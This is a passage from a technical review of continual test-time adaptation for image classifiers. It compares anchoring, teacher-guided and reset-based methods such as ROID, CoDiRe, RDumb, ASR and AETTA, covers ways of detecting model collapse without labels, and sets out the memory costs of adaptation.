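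In the earlier feedback loop, with 60% of the inputs at d = 1 and 40% at d = −1, the strength of the anchoring determines whether any labels change. Suppose a penalty pulls the shared bias b back toward zero with a force of κb. With κ = 0.2, b stops at about 0.4, before any label changes, but with κ = 0.05 it stops at 2.8, by which time every label is "dog". The threshold between these two outcomes is a κ of about 0.13.

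A strong penalty can also block a necessary correction. In the thick-fog example, b must fall by 3 or 4 to separate the cats from the dogs. But the average push from the images is at most 0.224, so with κ = 0.2, b can move at most 1.1. The right strength depends on the size of the shift, which the operator does not know.

ROID limits movement in another way. After each gradient update, it averages the new weights with the source weights:

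θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

With α = 0.99, for example, the influence of an update halves every 69 steps. If no single update moves the weights by more than s, they always stay within 99s of the source weights. CoTTA's random restoration, which resets each weight to its source value with a probability of 1%, has the same expected result as averaging 99% of each current weight with 1% of its source value, though each draw resets some weights completely and leaves the rest unchanged.

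Keeping a model near its source weights limits drift but does not guarantee accuracy. The DeYO runs by Shamsi and colleagues stayed about equally close to the source weights but differed widely in accuracy. ROID was steadily worse than the unadapted model on the repeated, class-correlated CIFAR-10-C stream.

CMF, the extension of ROID, lets the anchor move. It estimates the anchor with a Kalman filter, a standard way of combining a prediction with noisy observations. A moving anchor allows more adaptation, but it can also accumulate errors. This may be why CMF collapsed on CCC-Hard with a ResNet-50 while ROID did not, although the comparison does not isolate the cause.

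Choosing the strength of an anchor is difficult. Sójka and colleagues varied CoTTA's restoration rate on their repeated streams and found that the best value was 10% on CIFAR-10-C and 0.001% on DomainNet-126. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was slightly higher with no restoration (53.5%) than with the default rate of 0.1% (52.8%). Choosing the rate on ImageNet-C and using it everywhere raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

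### Guidance from a separate model

A frozen outside model provides targets that the adapting model's errors cannot change. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation*, use CLIP in this role. Their method, CoDiRe, combines CLIP's class scores with those of the adapting model and gives more weight to the more confident of the two. If m_C and m_A are the highest probabilities that CLIP and the adapting model assign to any class, CLIP's share is

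exp(m_C) / (exp(m_C) + exp(m_A))

The researchers avoided using entropy to measure confidence because one model can have lower entropy than the other on nearly all images without being more accurate.

The blended prediction is both the system's output and the adapting model's target. Since m_C and m_A lie between 0 and 1, each model's share of the blend is always between 27% and 73%, so the adapting model always influences its own target. CoDiRe also minimises entropy and adjusts each batch's predictions to fit an estimate of the class proportions. The feedback loop therefore remains partly in place.

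The table shows accuracy on single passes. The adapting model is a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C and a ResNet-50 on the other datasets. Office-Home and PACS test changes in visual style, such as from art to photographs or sketches.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | Office-Home | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 57.4% | 39.1% | 62.3% | 73.7% |
| Best adaptation method without CLIP | 80.6% | 59.6% | 62.0% | 82.2% |
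| CLIP alone | 74.4% | 35.9% | 78.7% | 98.2% |
| Tent averaged with CLIP | 86.3% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 97.6% |
| CoDiRe | 87.3% | 60.7% | 80.4% | 98.3% |

If CLIP is available, there is little reason to adapt to changes in image style. CLIP alone came within 0.1 points of CoDiRe on PACS and 1.7 points on Office-Home, with no further training and no risk of accumulated errors. CoDiRe also runs CLIP on every image, so it doesn't save the compute needed to run the larger model.

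The case for adapting is stronger on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, CLIP was less accurate than the unadapted ViT-B/16. Blending the two without training gave 48.1% accuracy, and training raised this to 60.7%. But SANTA reached 59.6% without CLIP, so CLIP added little. The clearest case for combining CLIP with adaptation is CIFAR-10-C. The paper's headline 10.55% improvement over CoTTA on ImageNet-C is relative, and the absolute difference is 5.8 percentage points.

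### Changing what the model learns from

ZeroSiam changes the loss so that the easiest ways to lower entropy become less attractive. It uses the features of each image in two branches. One sends them directly to the classifier and produces probabilities p_r. The other first sends them through a small linear layer, which initially leaves them unchanged, and produces p_o. The loss is

L = H(p_o) + D(p_o, p_r)

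where D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. Training treats p_r as a fixed target in the second term. The small layer can quickly learn simple shortcuts, such as enlarging every score or favouring one class. The two branches then disagree, and the second term resists the change.

The loss alone does not rule out collapse, because both of its terms would be zero if both branches gave the same class a probability of 1. Any protection must therefore come from how training proceeds, and Chen and colleagues' proof that entropy stays above a minimum depends on assumptions about that process.

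The experiments support ZeroSiam's design. On ImageNet-C images arranged by class, Tent reached 47.3% accuracy with a vision transformer and ZeroSiam reached 64.1%. Replacing ZeroSiam's trained layer with a fixed random one gave 60.7%, so most of the gain came from making the branches different. In the test that used only misclassified images, ZeroSiam averaged 52.0%, far above the filters. Its lead was smaller on a stream of 750,000 images that mixed all 15 corruptions, where it averaged 44.2% over five networks and EATA averaged 42.9%.

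SaTeen, the method that Liu and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tries to make predictions depend on the structure of an object. It cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the object's shape but keeps colours and textures. If p is the prediction for the intact image and p̃ the prediction for the shuffled one, the loss is

L₁ = H(p) + 0.4 Σ_c p̃_c log p_c

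The second term raises the score of class k in proportion to p_k − p̃_k. A class gains if the model gives it a higher probability for the intact image than for the shuffled one, as it should if the shape matters. If fog makes the model predict "geyser" equally strongly for both, this term has no effect, and minimising entropy still reinforces the mistake. But SaTeen also gives up to 16 times as much weight to images whose predictions depend strongly on their structure, so those images can outweigh the others.

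Another term compares images with one another. SaTeen finds the 64 directions in which the features of reliable images vary most and penalises features that lie outside them. It updates these directions as the stream continues. Unreliable images also contribute to this term, so SaTeen can learn from them without using their predicted labels.

On a continual ImageNet-C stream, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation was 30.6% accurate without adaptation, 43.2% with the shuffled-image loss and 47.1% with both terms. On fog alone, SaTeen reached 60.3%, whereas SAR had left the same network far below its unadapted accuracy.

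### Results from other research teams

EATA, SAR and CoTTA have often served as baselines for newer methods, so other teams have tested them widely. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the unadapted model, in percentage points.

| Study and benchmark | Recomputed statistics | EATA | SAR | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sójka and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C ×20 | +22.6 | +5.1 | +22.7 | −0.5 |
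| Sójka and colleagues, ImageNet-C ×20 | +13.4 | +25.3 | +21.9 | +34.8 |
| Sójka and colleagues, ImageNet-R ×20 | +3.4 | +13.0 | +11.1 | +14.3 |
| Sójka and colleagues, DomainNet-126 ×20 | −0.3 | +7.2 | +4.5 | −9.1 |
| Sójka and colleagues, CCC-Medium | +10.5 | +19.5 | +5.5 | −8.5 |
| Chen and colleagues (CoDiRe), CIFAR-10-C | +16.6 | +16.6 | +20.1 | +16.3 |
| Chen and colleagues (CoDiRe), ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 | – | +19.7 | +14.4 | +15.9 |
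| Chen and colleagues (CoDiRe), Office-Home | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −13.8 |
| Chen and colleagues (CoDiRe), PACS | +6.6 | +6.6 | +6.8 | +8.5 |
| Liu and colleagues (SaTeen), ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 | – | +10.9 | +10.6 | +1.0 |
| Tian and Lyu, CIFAR-10-C | +23.1 | +25.7 | +23.2 | +27.2 |

EATA and SAR beat the unadapted model in every test except Office-Home, but on datasets with few classes, much of the gain comes from recomputed statistics. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, Office-Home and PACS, EATA's accuracy was within 0.2 points of what recomputed statistics alone achieved, probably because its redundancy test again rejected nearly every image. On the repeated CIFAR-10-C stream, EATA's training reduced accuracy by 17.5 points compared with recomputed statistics alone. SAR was 5 points less accurate than recomputed statistics on CCC-Medium.

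CoTTA had both the largest gains and the largest losses in the table. Sójka and colleagues ran it with one altered copy per image instead of 32, to save time. In a separate check, 32 copies gave higher accuracy on repeated CIFAR-10-C, but both versions eventually collapsed.

In outside tests, ROID held up on CCC with a ResNet-50 but failed on class-correlated images. The evidence for the frozen teacher, CoDiRe, ZeroSiam and SaTeen comes from the papers that introduced them. Of these four newer safeguards, only the frozen teacher has results on CCC. ZeroSiam shares an author with EATA and SAR, so its comparisons with those methods are not fully independent.

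## When should an adapted model be reset, and how can failure be seen without labels?

A reset returns weights to their source values, which removes the errors that have built up in them. CoTTA resets a few random weights at every step, and ROID moves all the weights part of the way back, but both can still lose accuracy on long streams. A full reset is more thorough, but it is hard to know when to do one because the operator has no labels to show that the model has started to fail.

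### RDumb's fixed schedule

Press and colleagues proposed the simplest schedule, RDumb, in the same paper as CCC. RDumb adapts γ and β by minimising entropy with ETA's loss, which filters out uncertain and repetitive predictions. It restores the source weights after every 1,000 updates. With batches of 64, it resets every 64,000 images, or about every 36 minutes for video at 30 frames per second.

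The reset interval was chosen using four corruptions that were not in the main test. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 updates, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. Long intervals reduced accuracy only slightly in this test because ETA adapts to a new corruption within about 200 updates, and its accuracy then declines slowly.

The table compares RDumb with the best of the study's eight other adaptation methods on a ResNet-50. ImageNet-3DCC is a set of 12 corruptions that account for the distances between objects.

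| Benchmark | Unadapted | Best other method | RDumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined ImageNet-C | 18.0% | 43.8% (ETA) | 46.5% |
| Joined ImageNet-3DCC | 31.5% | 43.6% (EATA) | 45.2% |
| CCC-Easy | 34.1% | 48.2% (EATA) | 49.3% |
| CCC-Medium | 17.3% | 35.4% (EATA) | 38.9% |
| CCC-Hard | 1.5% | 8.7% (EATA) | 9.6% |

RDumb matched or beat the 2023 methods on every benchmark, although its lead on CCC-Hard was smaller than the variation between runs. On CCC-Medium, RDumb raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 42.0% to 50.2%, while EATA did worse than no adaptation. The ranking was less consistent on CCC-Hard, where EATA beat RDumb on four of nine architectures.

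Resetting on a fixed schedule limits the damage from bad updates. Under plain gradient descent, the current weights differ from the source weights by the sum of the updates since the last reset. If the model is reset every 1,000 updates, the learning rate is η and no gradient has norm greater than G, the weights stay within 1,000ηG of the source. Each reset also removes the effect of earlier errors on the weights.

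This bound on the weights does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can fail within a single interval. On CCC-Hard, a Swin transformer was 9.3% accurate without adaptation and 8.0% with RDumb. Lim and colleagues found that ViT-Tiny, a very small vision transformer, was 0.10% accurate on CCC-Hard with ROID, the same as random guessing, and that periodic resets did not improve this.

### What a full reset costs

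A full reset deletes useful adaptation along with the errors. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets on CCC-Hard. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by an average of 4.3 points, and the other 40% lowered it by an average of 11.6 points. Overall, resets immediately lowered accuracy by about 2 points, which later gains had to make up.

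After a harmful reset, the model needed an average of 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the interval. This may overstate the delay, since Lim and colleagues counted the model as recovered only when it matched its best performance on any of the ten batches before the reset.

The loss from resetting is easiest to see when the same conditions keep returning. On the repeated noise and contrast images, one visit to all four conditions takes about 312 batches, so RDumb resets roughly every three visits. Its accuracy rose from 30.7% on the first visit to 36.8% on the third, then fell back to 30.7% on the fourth. Over 20 visits it averaged 34.7%, compared with 35.9% for ETA without resets. Resetting had little benefit here because ETA did not collapse on these images.

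The best reset interval also varies between methods. Lim and colleagues tried fixed intervals in a version of their own method, which includes a penalty that depends on earlier resets. Average accuracy on CCC was 7.7% with resets every 1,000 batches, the interval RDumb uses, and 35.9% with resets every 20,000.

### Adaptive and Selective Reset

Lim and colleagues propose Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which determines when to reset and which layers to restore. It can run on top of ETA, ROID and other methods.

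To decide when, ASR measures how strongly a batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes. It averages the class scores over the batch, converts the averages into probabilities p̂ with softmax, and computes

Cₜ = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c

This is negative entropy. With 1,000 classes, it ranges from −6.91, when p̂ is uniform, to 0, when one class has probability 1.

Averaging the scores before applying softmax gives confident predictions more influence. Suppose a batch contains two images, and the dog score minus the cat score is 6 for one and −1 for the other. The average difference is 2.5, so "dog" gets a probability of 0.92 and Cₜ is −0.27. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.63 and a Cₜ of −0.66, which suggests much less concentration. In a test on CCC-Hard, ASR reached only 0.69% accuracy when it used averaged probabilities.

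ASR compares Cₜ with a moving average of earlier values:

C̄ₜ = μ C̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) Cₜ

It resets when Cₜ exceeds C̄ₜ₋₁. After a reset, the average restarts at a deliberately high value to give the model time to adapt before another reset becomes likely. For a ResNet-50 with C classes, this value is −log(C/2), or −6.21 on ImageNet.

The average changes only when Cₜ is at or below it, so it can only fall between resets. If Cₜ stayed around −6.8, the average would sink towards that level until an ordinary fluctuation crossed it. ASR therefore resets healthy models too, and μ controls how long it waits. For a ResNet-50,

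μ = 0.85 + 0.15φ

where φ is the share of predictions on which the adapted and source models disagree. In this example, the average takes about 270 batches to come within 0.01 of −6.8 if φ is 0.9, and about 2,700 if φ is 0.99. The adapted model thus gets more time under severe shifts, when it differs most from the source model.

When a reset occurs, ASR restores a share r of the layers, starting from the output:

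r = 0.5 + 20 (Cₜ − C̄ₜ₋₁), up to a maximum of 1

If the excess is 0.01, the method restores the last 70% of the layers, and at 0.025 or above it restores all of them. Lim and colleagues restore layers starting from the output because earlier research on wrong labels found that damage begins in the last layers.

A penalty then helps to recover what the reset deleted:

λ Σᵢ F̄ᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

Like EATA's penalty, it uses Fisher information F̄ᵢ to measure each weight's importance, but θ̄ᵢ is an average of earlier adapted weights instead of the source weight. Between resets, ASR averages all steps equally, because the most recent weights are the most likely to contain errors. At each reset, it merges this average into a longer-term one. The strength λ is 5φ², so the penalty is strongest when the adapted and source models disagree most.

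### How well selective resets work

The table shows average accuracy over nine runs at each level of CCC, with a ResNet-50.

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.88% | 40.47% | 12.48% |
| ROID with RDumb's resets | 49.69% | 40.05% | 15.41% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.41% | 42.80% | 22.21% |

ASR's 44% improvement on CCC-Hard is relative, and the absolute gain over RDumb's resets is 6.8 points. The gain is consistent across runs, since ASR's worst run (20.4%) beat the best run with periodic resets (18.0%). With ViT-B/16, however, periodic resets provided most of the benefit, raising ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard from 14.3% to 25.7%, while ASR raised it to 28.1%.

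Lim and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of ASR one at a time, using a single run at each level. These are the results for CCC-Hard.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ROID alone | 11.81% |
| Complete ASR | 21.36% |
| Reset every 20,000 batches | 17.16% |
| Reset of all layers every time | 15.99% |
| No recovery penalty | 20.18% |
| Constant penalty strength | 20.27% |
| Constant μ | 20.70% |

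The timing and the choice of layers matter most. A simpler rule that always reset the last half of the layers reached 20.80%, so most of the benefit of selective resets comes from leaving the early layers unchanged during a reset.

ASR has more settings than RDumb, and some of them greatly affect accuracy. Small changes to the numerical settings made little difference, but replacing the formula for μ with μ = φ reduced accuracy on CCC-Hard from 21.36% to 0.31%. The same change slightly improved accuracy on CCC-Easy, so a trial on mild conditions would not have revealed the problem. Lim and colleagues tuned the settings on 5% of one CCC-Hard run, which is also one of the nine runs in the main results, and then used them on every dataset.

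Lim and colleagues also compared the reset rules on their irregular version of CCC. On CCC-Hard, RDumb's resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0% with regular timing but lowered it from 16.5% to 16.0% with irregular timing. ASR scored 21.2% with regular timing and 21.6% with irregular timing. Whether resetting at a fixed interval helps can therefore depend on the stream's timing.

ASR also did well when the same conditions recurred. On the repeated noise and contrast images, ROID with ASR improved from 35.7% on the first visit to 43.0% on the twentieth, while ROID alone ended at 38.0%.

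### Drift detection in RDumb++

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, keeps RDumb's loss but replaces its schedule with a test for sudden changes in the predictions. One version tracks the entropy H and computes

z = |H − m| / s

where m and s are moving estimates of the mean and standard deviation of H. It resets when z is greater than 2.5. Another version applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the current probabilities differ from a reference built from earlier ones. Each version can restore the source weights fully or move the current weights part of the way towards them.

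The tests used a ResNet-50 on CCC-Medium, with 1 million images per run instead of the usual 7.5 million. The columns give the number of images at each step of a transition, so the conditions change fastest on the left.

| Method | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDumb | 37.4% | 42.7% | 44.7% | 41.6% |
| Entropy test, full reset | 43.1% | 44.3% | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| Entropy test, partial reset | 40.2% | 40.6% | 44.3% | 41.7% |
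| Divergence test, full reset | 42.7% | 43.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Divergence test, partial reset | 43.4% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 41.7% |

Full resets gained 2 to 3 points on average, mostly on the fastest streams, while partial resets gained almost nothing. Mishra attributes the improvement to resetting when the corruption changes abruptly. But CCC blends its corruptions gradually, so the test may be responding to something else. If entropy varied normally around a steady mean, z would exceed 2.5 by chance about once in 80 measurements. So some of the resets probably happened by chance, and the paper does not count them.

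Entropy can also change without damage to the model, so the arrival of snow can trigger a reset when the model is working well. A slow collapse may go undetected because the moving mean falls with the entropy. ASR is less likely to miss a slow collapse because its average never rises as concentration grows.

### Separate weights for returning conditions

A reset deletes what the model learned about fog, even if fog returns the next morning. Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *ReservoirTTA*, keep a separate set of adapted weights for each condition instead. Their method can be added to others such as EATA and works in four steps:

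1. A second, frozen network called VGG-19 processes the batch. The variances of its early features describe the style of the images, such as their texture and contrast.
2. The system compares this description with the centres of the style groups it has already found. If all of them are too far away, it starts a new group, up to a fixed maximum.
3. A new group copies the existing set of weights whose predictions on the batch are the most confident and varied. After that, only batches closest to the group's centre update its weights.
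4. For prediction, the system averages all the sets of weights, giving more influence to groups with similar styles.

The method stores only the trainable weights for each group. It uses a frozen network to identify conditions, so errors in the classifier cannot affect the grouping.

Vray and colleagues support the design with an analysis of noisy updates. If each gradient has variance V, the variance of the weights after t steps is about tη²V, so it grows without limit. Averaging the weights with the source weights at every step, as ROID does, keeps it below

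η²V · α² / (1 − α²)

where α is the share of the current weights. With α = 0.99, the limit equals the variance from about 49 ordinary steps. From the variance, they derive an upper bound on the probability that the weights move too far from the best ones. However, the proof assumes that the average path of the weights leads to the best weights for the task. It covers random errors but excludes the feedback loop in which biased predictions push the model steadily in the wrong direction.

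Vray and colleagues report that ReservoirTTA was more accurate than earlier methods over 20 visits on ImageNet-C and the CIFAR benchmarks. It did less well in tests by Lim and colleagues, raising ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard from 12.5% to 13.7% but lowering its average accuracy on the repeated noise and contrast images from 38.0% to 36.8%. Three of those four conditions are similar kinds of noise, so keeping separate weights may have helped little. ETA with ReservoirTTA was only 1.2% accurate on CCC-Hard, which suggests that errors can still accumulate within each set of weights.

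### Class concentration

An operator can count how often the model predicts each class, which takes almost no computation. On CCC-Hard, Lim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between ETA's accuracy and their measure of how concentrated the predictions were. All classes were equally common in that stream, so predictions concentrated on a few classes had to include errors.

If the operator knows the true class proportions, counting the predictions for each class gives a lower bound on the error rate. Suppose the model assigns a share s of the inputs to a class whose true share is π. At most π of the inputs can be correct predictions of that class, so at least s − π are wrong. In the foggy images, the model labeled 99.3% "geyser" when only 0.2% were geysers, so at least 99.1% of its predictions were wrong. A low bound doesn't show that the model is accurate, because a model can predict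 every class in the right proportion and still confuse the classes with one another.

When the true class proportions are unknown, predictions concentrated in a few classes are not enough on their own to distinguish a failed model from a real change in the data. If a herd of zebras walks past a wildlife camera, a healthy model and a collapsed one may both label every image "zebra".

Lim and colleagues argue that ASR tolerates this because its moving average rises when predictions become more skewed. But under the published rule, any value above the average triggers a reset instead of raising the average. For example, if a batch contains only zebras and the average "zebra" score is 10 points above every other score, Cₜ is about −0.5 on ImageNet. This is far above the starting level of −6.21, so ASR would restore the whole network after every such batch.

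In their results, unnecessary resets seem to do little harm, which may be another reason for the tolerance. On joined ImageNet-C, ROID with ASR had an accuracy of 49.5% with classes in random order and 49.1% with correlated classes. In a separate test, a lower threshold caused more false alarms and still improved accuracy. These streams do not show what happens if one class fills the view for several minutes, when constant resets could prevent the model from adapting at all.

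### Disagreement with the source model

The operator can also keep the source model, run it on the same inputs and measure φ, the share of predictions that differ. Two models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where their predictions differ. It follows that

accuracy of the adapted model ≥ accuracy of the source model − φ

This holds for any batch, regardless of its mixture of classes or the type of shift. If φ is 5%, adaptation has lowered accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

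The guarantee is least useful when adaptation helps most. If the source model is 2% accurate and the adapted model is 30% accurate, they must disagree on at least 28% of the inputs. A collapsed model would also disagree with the source model, so a large φ shows that adaptation has changed many predictions but not whether they got better or worse.

A change in class frequencies can also raise φ. Suppose adaptation has changed only how the model tells leopards from jaguars. The two models agree while the camera photographs deer, then start to disagree when leopards arrive, even though no weights have changed. The lower bound on accuracy still holds, but an alarm triggered by this rise in φ would falsely signal new damage.

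### Estimated accuracy

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates accuracy from how stable the predictions are. It runs each batch through the adapted model once normally and ten more times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. It then measures the share of dropout predictions that differ from the normal ones.

Disagreement equals error under two assumptions. Suppose that the ten versions behave like independently trained models, and that a share q_k of such models assigns a given input to class k. Two of them then disagree with probability

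Σ_k q_k (1 − q_k)

The other assumption is calibration, which means that when a share q_k of the models predicts class k, the input belongs to that class with probability q_k. A model that predicts class k is then wrong with probability 1 − q_k, and averaging this probability over the models' predictions gives the same sum.

Collapse breaks the second assumption, because every version gives the same wrong answer and disagreement falls to zero. AETTA therefore multiplies the disagreement D by a correction:

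estimated error = D · (E / E_max)⁻³

E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and E_max is the entropy when all classes are equally likely. If E is half of E_max, the estimated error is eight times the disagreement. Lee and colleagues prove a version of the result for overconfident models, but it contains constants that an operator cannot know. The formula used in practice replaces one of these constants with the entropy correction and drops another term, so the theorem does not guarantee the formula's estimates.

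They tested it with a ResNet-18, six adaptation methods and 15 corruptions, one after another. The table gives the average per-batch difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Basis of the estimate | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 15.3 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| Accuracy on labelled source images | 14.0 | 22.3 | 26.2 |
| Agreement with the source model on perturbed images | 20.5 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
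| AETTA | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

Using confidence to estimate accuracy was most misleading when the model had failed. For Tent on CIFAR-100-C, the estimate was off by 58 points, compared with 6 for AETTA. Agreement with the source model was less accurate when adaptation had worked. Its estimate was within 2 points for EATA, which had failed on that benchmark, but off by 25 for SAR, which had adapted well.

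The correction assumes that the true classes are balanced, so a real change in class frequencies can look like collapse. Suppose a ten-class model receives a batch with equal numbers of only two classes and predicts almost all of them correctly and confidently. E is then log 2 and E_max is log 10, so the correction is about 37. If 2% of the predictions change under dropout, AETTA estimates an error of 73%. With 1,000 classes, a batch of 64 images is too small to look balanced. Even if the model confidently assigns each image to a different class, the correction is 4.6.

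Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to trigger resets, restoring the source model when the last five estimates are lower than the five before them, or when estimated accuracy falls below a limit such as 20%. The table shows how much each reset rule changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same adaptation method without the rule. Resetting whenever the corruption changes requires knowing exactly when that happens, which an operator normally would not know.

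| Reset rule | Tent | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | RoTTA | Average, including a sixth method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every batch | +33.6 | +51.3 | −7.0 | +1.7 | −22.6 | +5.1 |
| At every change of corruption | +38.9 | +22.2 | −3.3 | +1.5 | −7.6 | +8.7 |
| Based on AETTA | +36.8 | +48.6 | −5.7 | +1.6 | −6.0 | +11.7 |

Almost all of AETTA's average gain came from helping Tent and EATA recover. It made SAR and RoTTA worse by resetting them when they were working. Resetting at every change of corruption helped EATA much less than AETTA did, probably because the model had time to fail before the next change. The 20% limit would also be unsuitable for CCC-Hard, because even the best results there are close to 20%, so the rule would reset the model most of the time.

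### Sequential tests of risk

Checking for failure after every batch can make a false alarm almost certain. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each batch, the chance of at least one in 100 independent batches is over 99%. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) avoids this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that have a chosen probability of holding at all steps of the stream at once.

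The alarm compares an upper bound on the model's risk on source data with a lower bound on its average risk in deployment. Risk can be the error rate, for example. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, the increase is unlikely to be chance. The upper bound requires labelled source examples from before deployment, and adds a margin of

√(log(1/α) / N)

to the measured risk, where N is the number of examples and α the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With α = 0.05, the margin is 5.5 points for 1,000 examples and 1.7 points for 10,000.

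The lower bound has to work without labels, so it uses an uncertainty score u and flags inputs with a score above a threshold λ. Some flagged inputs will be correct predictions, and the bound must subtract them:

error rate ≥ share flagged − share flagged but correct

The operator can count the flagged inputs but does not know which of them the model predicted correctly. The method therefore uses the labelled source data to estimate how often correct predictions get flagged. This estimate is valid only if correct predictions get flagged no more often in deployment than on the source data.

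A change in class frequencies can break that condition. Suppose the model always has low confidence on images of foxes but usually classifies them correctly. If foxes go from 1% of the images to 30%, many more correct predictions get flagged, and the alarm can go off even though the error rate has not changed.

The absence of an alarm does not show that the model works. If u is the entropy of the predictions, a collapsed model has low uncertainty, so few inputs are flagged and the lower bound is close to zero. That bound is valid but does not reveal the failure. The bound also covers average risk since the start of the stream, so a late failure takes time to detect. If the error rate was 20% for 10,000 inputs and then jumped to 90%, the average would need about 770 more inputs to pass 25%, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty.

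Even a correct alarm does not show why the error rate rose. If a camera starts photographing more of the species that the model has always been worse at classifying, the model's error rate will rise, but restoring the source weights would not lower it.

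## What does adaptation cost in memory and time?

A classifier that only predicts can discard each layer's output once later layers have used it. Backpropagation requires keeping many of these outputs, and they usually take up far more memory than the weights. Adapting also takes time, so a method that gains accuracy on an ordinary benchmark can lose that gain when images arrive on a fixed schedule.

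### What has to fit in memory

Besides its weights, an adapting model stores a gradient for every trained weight. Many training rules also keep an optimiser state of one or two running averages per trained weight, and some methods hold extra copies of the model, such as a teacher. The rest is activation memory, which holds the layer outputs that backpropagation needs.

The table gives approximate sizes for a ResNet-50 that processes 64 images at a time and stores each number in 32 bits (4 bytes). *SURGEON* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the measured size of the activations, and the other rows are calculated from the number of weights.

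| Memory for | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 MB | 100 MB |
| Gradients | under 1 MB | 100 MB |
| Optimiser state | under 2 MB | 100 to 200 MB |
| Extra copies | under 1 MB, if it resets | 200 MB |
| Activations | 2,714 MB | 5,317 MB |

Tent trains less than 1% of the weights that CoTTA trains, but it needs about half as much activation memory.

### Why training few weights saves little

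One layer is enough to show the problem. Early in ResNet-50, a batch normalisation layer receives 256 channels, each a grid of 56 by 56 positions. A batch of 64 images gives it

64 × 256 × 56 × 56 ≈ 51.4 million values

The layer's activations take up about 206 MB at 4 bytes each. Its 256 scales and 256 shifts, the affine parameters, take up 2 KB. The activations take up about 100,000 times as much memory as the parameters they are used to train.

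To see why the layer has to keep them, write x̂ for a normalised value, so that the output is y = γx̂ + β, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to y. The gradients for one channel are

∂L/∂γ = Σ g x̂ and ∂L/∂β = Σ g

where the sums run over every image and position. The gradient for γ uses every x̂. The gradient for β uses none of them, but training β alone would not free the memory. When the mean and variance come from the current batch, each value also affects how the layer normalises all the others, and the gradient passed back to earlier layers is

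∂L/∂x = (γ/σ) [g − mean(g) − x̂ · mean(g x̂)]

(ignoring the small constant ε), which again contains x̂.

*EcoTTA* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that a layer must store its input only if its weights are being trained, because the input is needed to compute the gradient for those weights. A frozen convolution takes less memory because it can pass the gradient back using only its weights. ReLU needs one bit per value, to record whether the value was positive. So when only normalisation layers are trained, the stored activations are mainly those layers' inputs.

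ResNet-50 has 53 batch normalisation layers, whose inputs total 11.1 million values per image. For 64 images, this comes to 2,713 MB (taking 1 MB as 1,048,576 bytes), almost exactly what Ma and colleagues report for Tent. CoTTA also trains the convolutions, so it has to store their inputs too.

Activation memory grows with the batch size and the number of layers that learn, as *FoCTTA* (2025) notes, while the memory for weights stays the same. Using a smaller batch is the simplest way to save memory, but small batches give poor normalisation statistics. Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. It leaves the gradients unchanged but adds roughly one forward pass.

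### Storing fewer activations: MECTA, EcoTTA and SURGEON

MECTA (2023) saves memory by using smaller batches and storing activations for fewer channels and layers. It uses batch normalisation statistics to choose which layers to update, so it is poorly suited to most transformers, which have few or no batch normalisation layers.

EcoTTA freezes the original network and adds small trainable modules. Song and colleagues divide the network into four or five parts and attach a module to each, consisting of a batch normalisation layer and one convolution block. During use, only these modules learn and need stored activations. The loss is

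L = H + 0.5 Σ_k ‖x̃_k − x_k‖₁

Here H is the entropy of sufficiently confident predictions, x_k is the output of the k-th frozen part, and x̃_k is that output after the module changes it. The second term keeps the adapted features close to the original ones without requiring a second copy of the network.

EcoTTA's modules need training before deployment, for ten passes through the training data on CIFAR and three on ImageNet, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use it. However, a small part of the training set is enough. On CIFAR-100-C, the error was 37.2% with 5% of the training images and 36.3% with all of them.

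SURGEON leaves the network as it is and stores only part of each layer's activations. It uses the complete activations to calculate the next layer's output, so the current prediction does not change. For layer i, it computes two quantities:

- G_i, the root mean square of the gradients of the layer's weights
- M_i = −log(m_i / Σ_j m_j), where m_i is the size of the layer's activations

It divides each quantity by its largest value over all layers and multiplies the two results to get an importance I_i. The share of activations to discard is

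p_i = 1 − I_i / max_j I_j

Suppose a network has two layers. The first holds 80% of the activations and has gradients twice as large as the second's. M is then 0.22 for the first layer and 1.61 for the second, or 0.14 and 1 after scaling. Multiplying these by the scaled gradients, 1 and 0.5, gives importances of 0.14 and 0.5. SURGEON discards 72% of the first layer's activations and none of the second's, which saves 58% of the total. Recording which values it kept adds one bit per value, or about 3% of the original size.

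SURGEON needs an extra forward and backward pass for every batch to compute its importance scores. It can keep this pass small by running it on a few images or by discarding 90% of the activations in every layer.

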